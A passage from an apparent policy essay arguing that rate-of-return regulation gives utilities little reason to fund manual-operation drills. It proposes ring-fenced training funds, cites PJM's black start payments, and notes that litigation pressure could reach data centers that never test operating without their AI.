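where *B* is the value of its equipment, less depreciation, and *r* is the permitted rate of return. Training and drills count as operating costs, so customers pay for them. A $20 million program spread over 2 million customers would cost each about $10 a year. Since every customer in the area pays and the local network has no competitor, the utility doesn't lose business by keeping its skills.

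Under the formula, however, a utility earns a return on equipment such as a spare transformer or a manual switch, which adds to *B*, but not on drills. A utility that cuts training between price reviews can usually keep the savings until the next one. Regulators could set aside money for manual practice and make the utility give back whatever it doesn't spend. PJM already does something similar for generators. It pays owners to keep black start units ready, charges transmission network users for this, and can withhold payment from a unit that fails its test.

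Data centers and fabs don't have regulated prices, so this wouldn't cover them. A rule that applied to every domestic competitor would help, as requalification does for nuclear plants, but it wouldn't bind rivals abroad. Lawsuits might add some pressure. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that companies will find CISA's voluntary advice hard to ignore in insurance disputes or litigation after an incident. A data center owner that had never tested running without its AI might then have to explain why to a court or an insurer.
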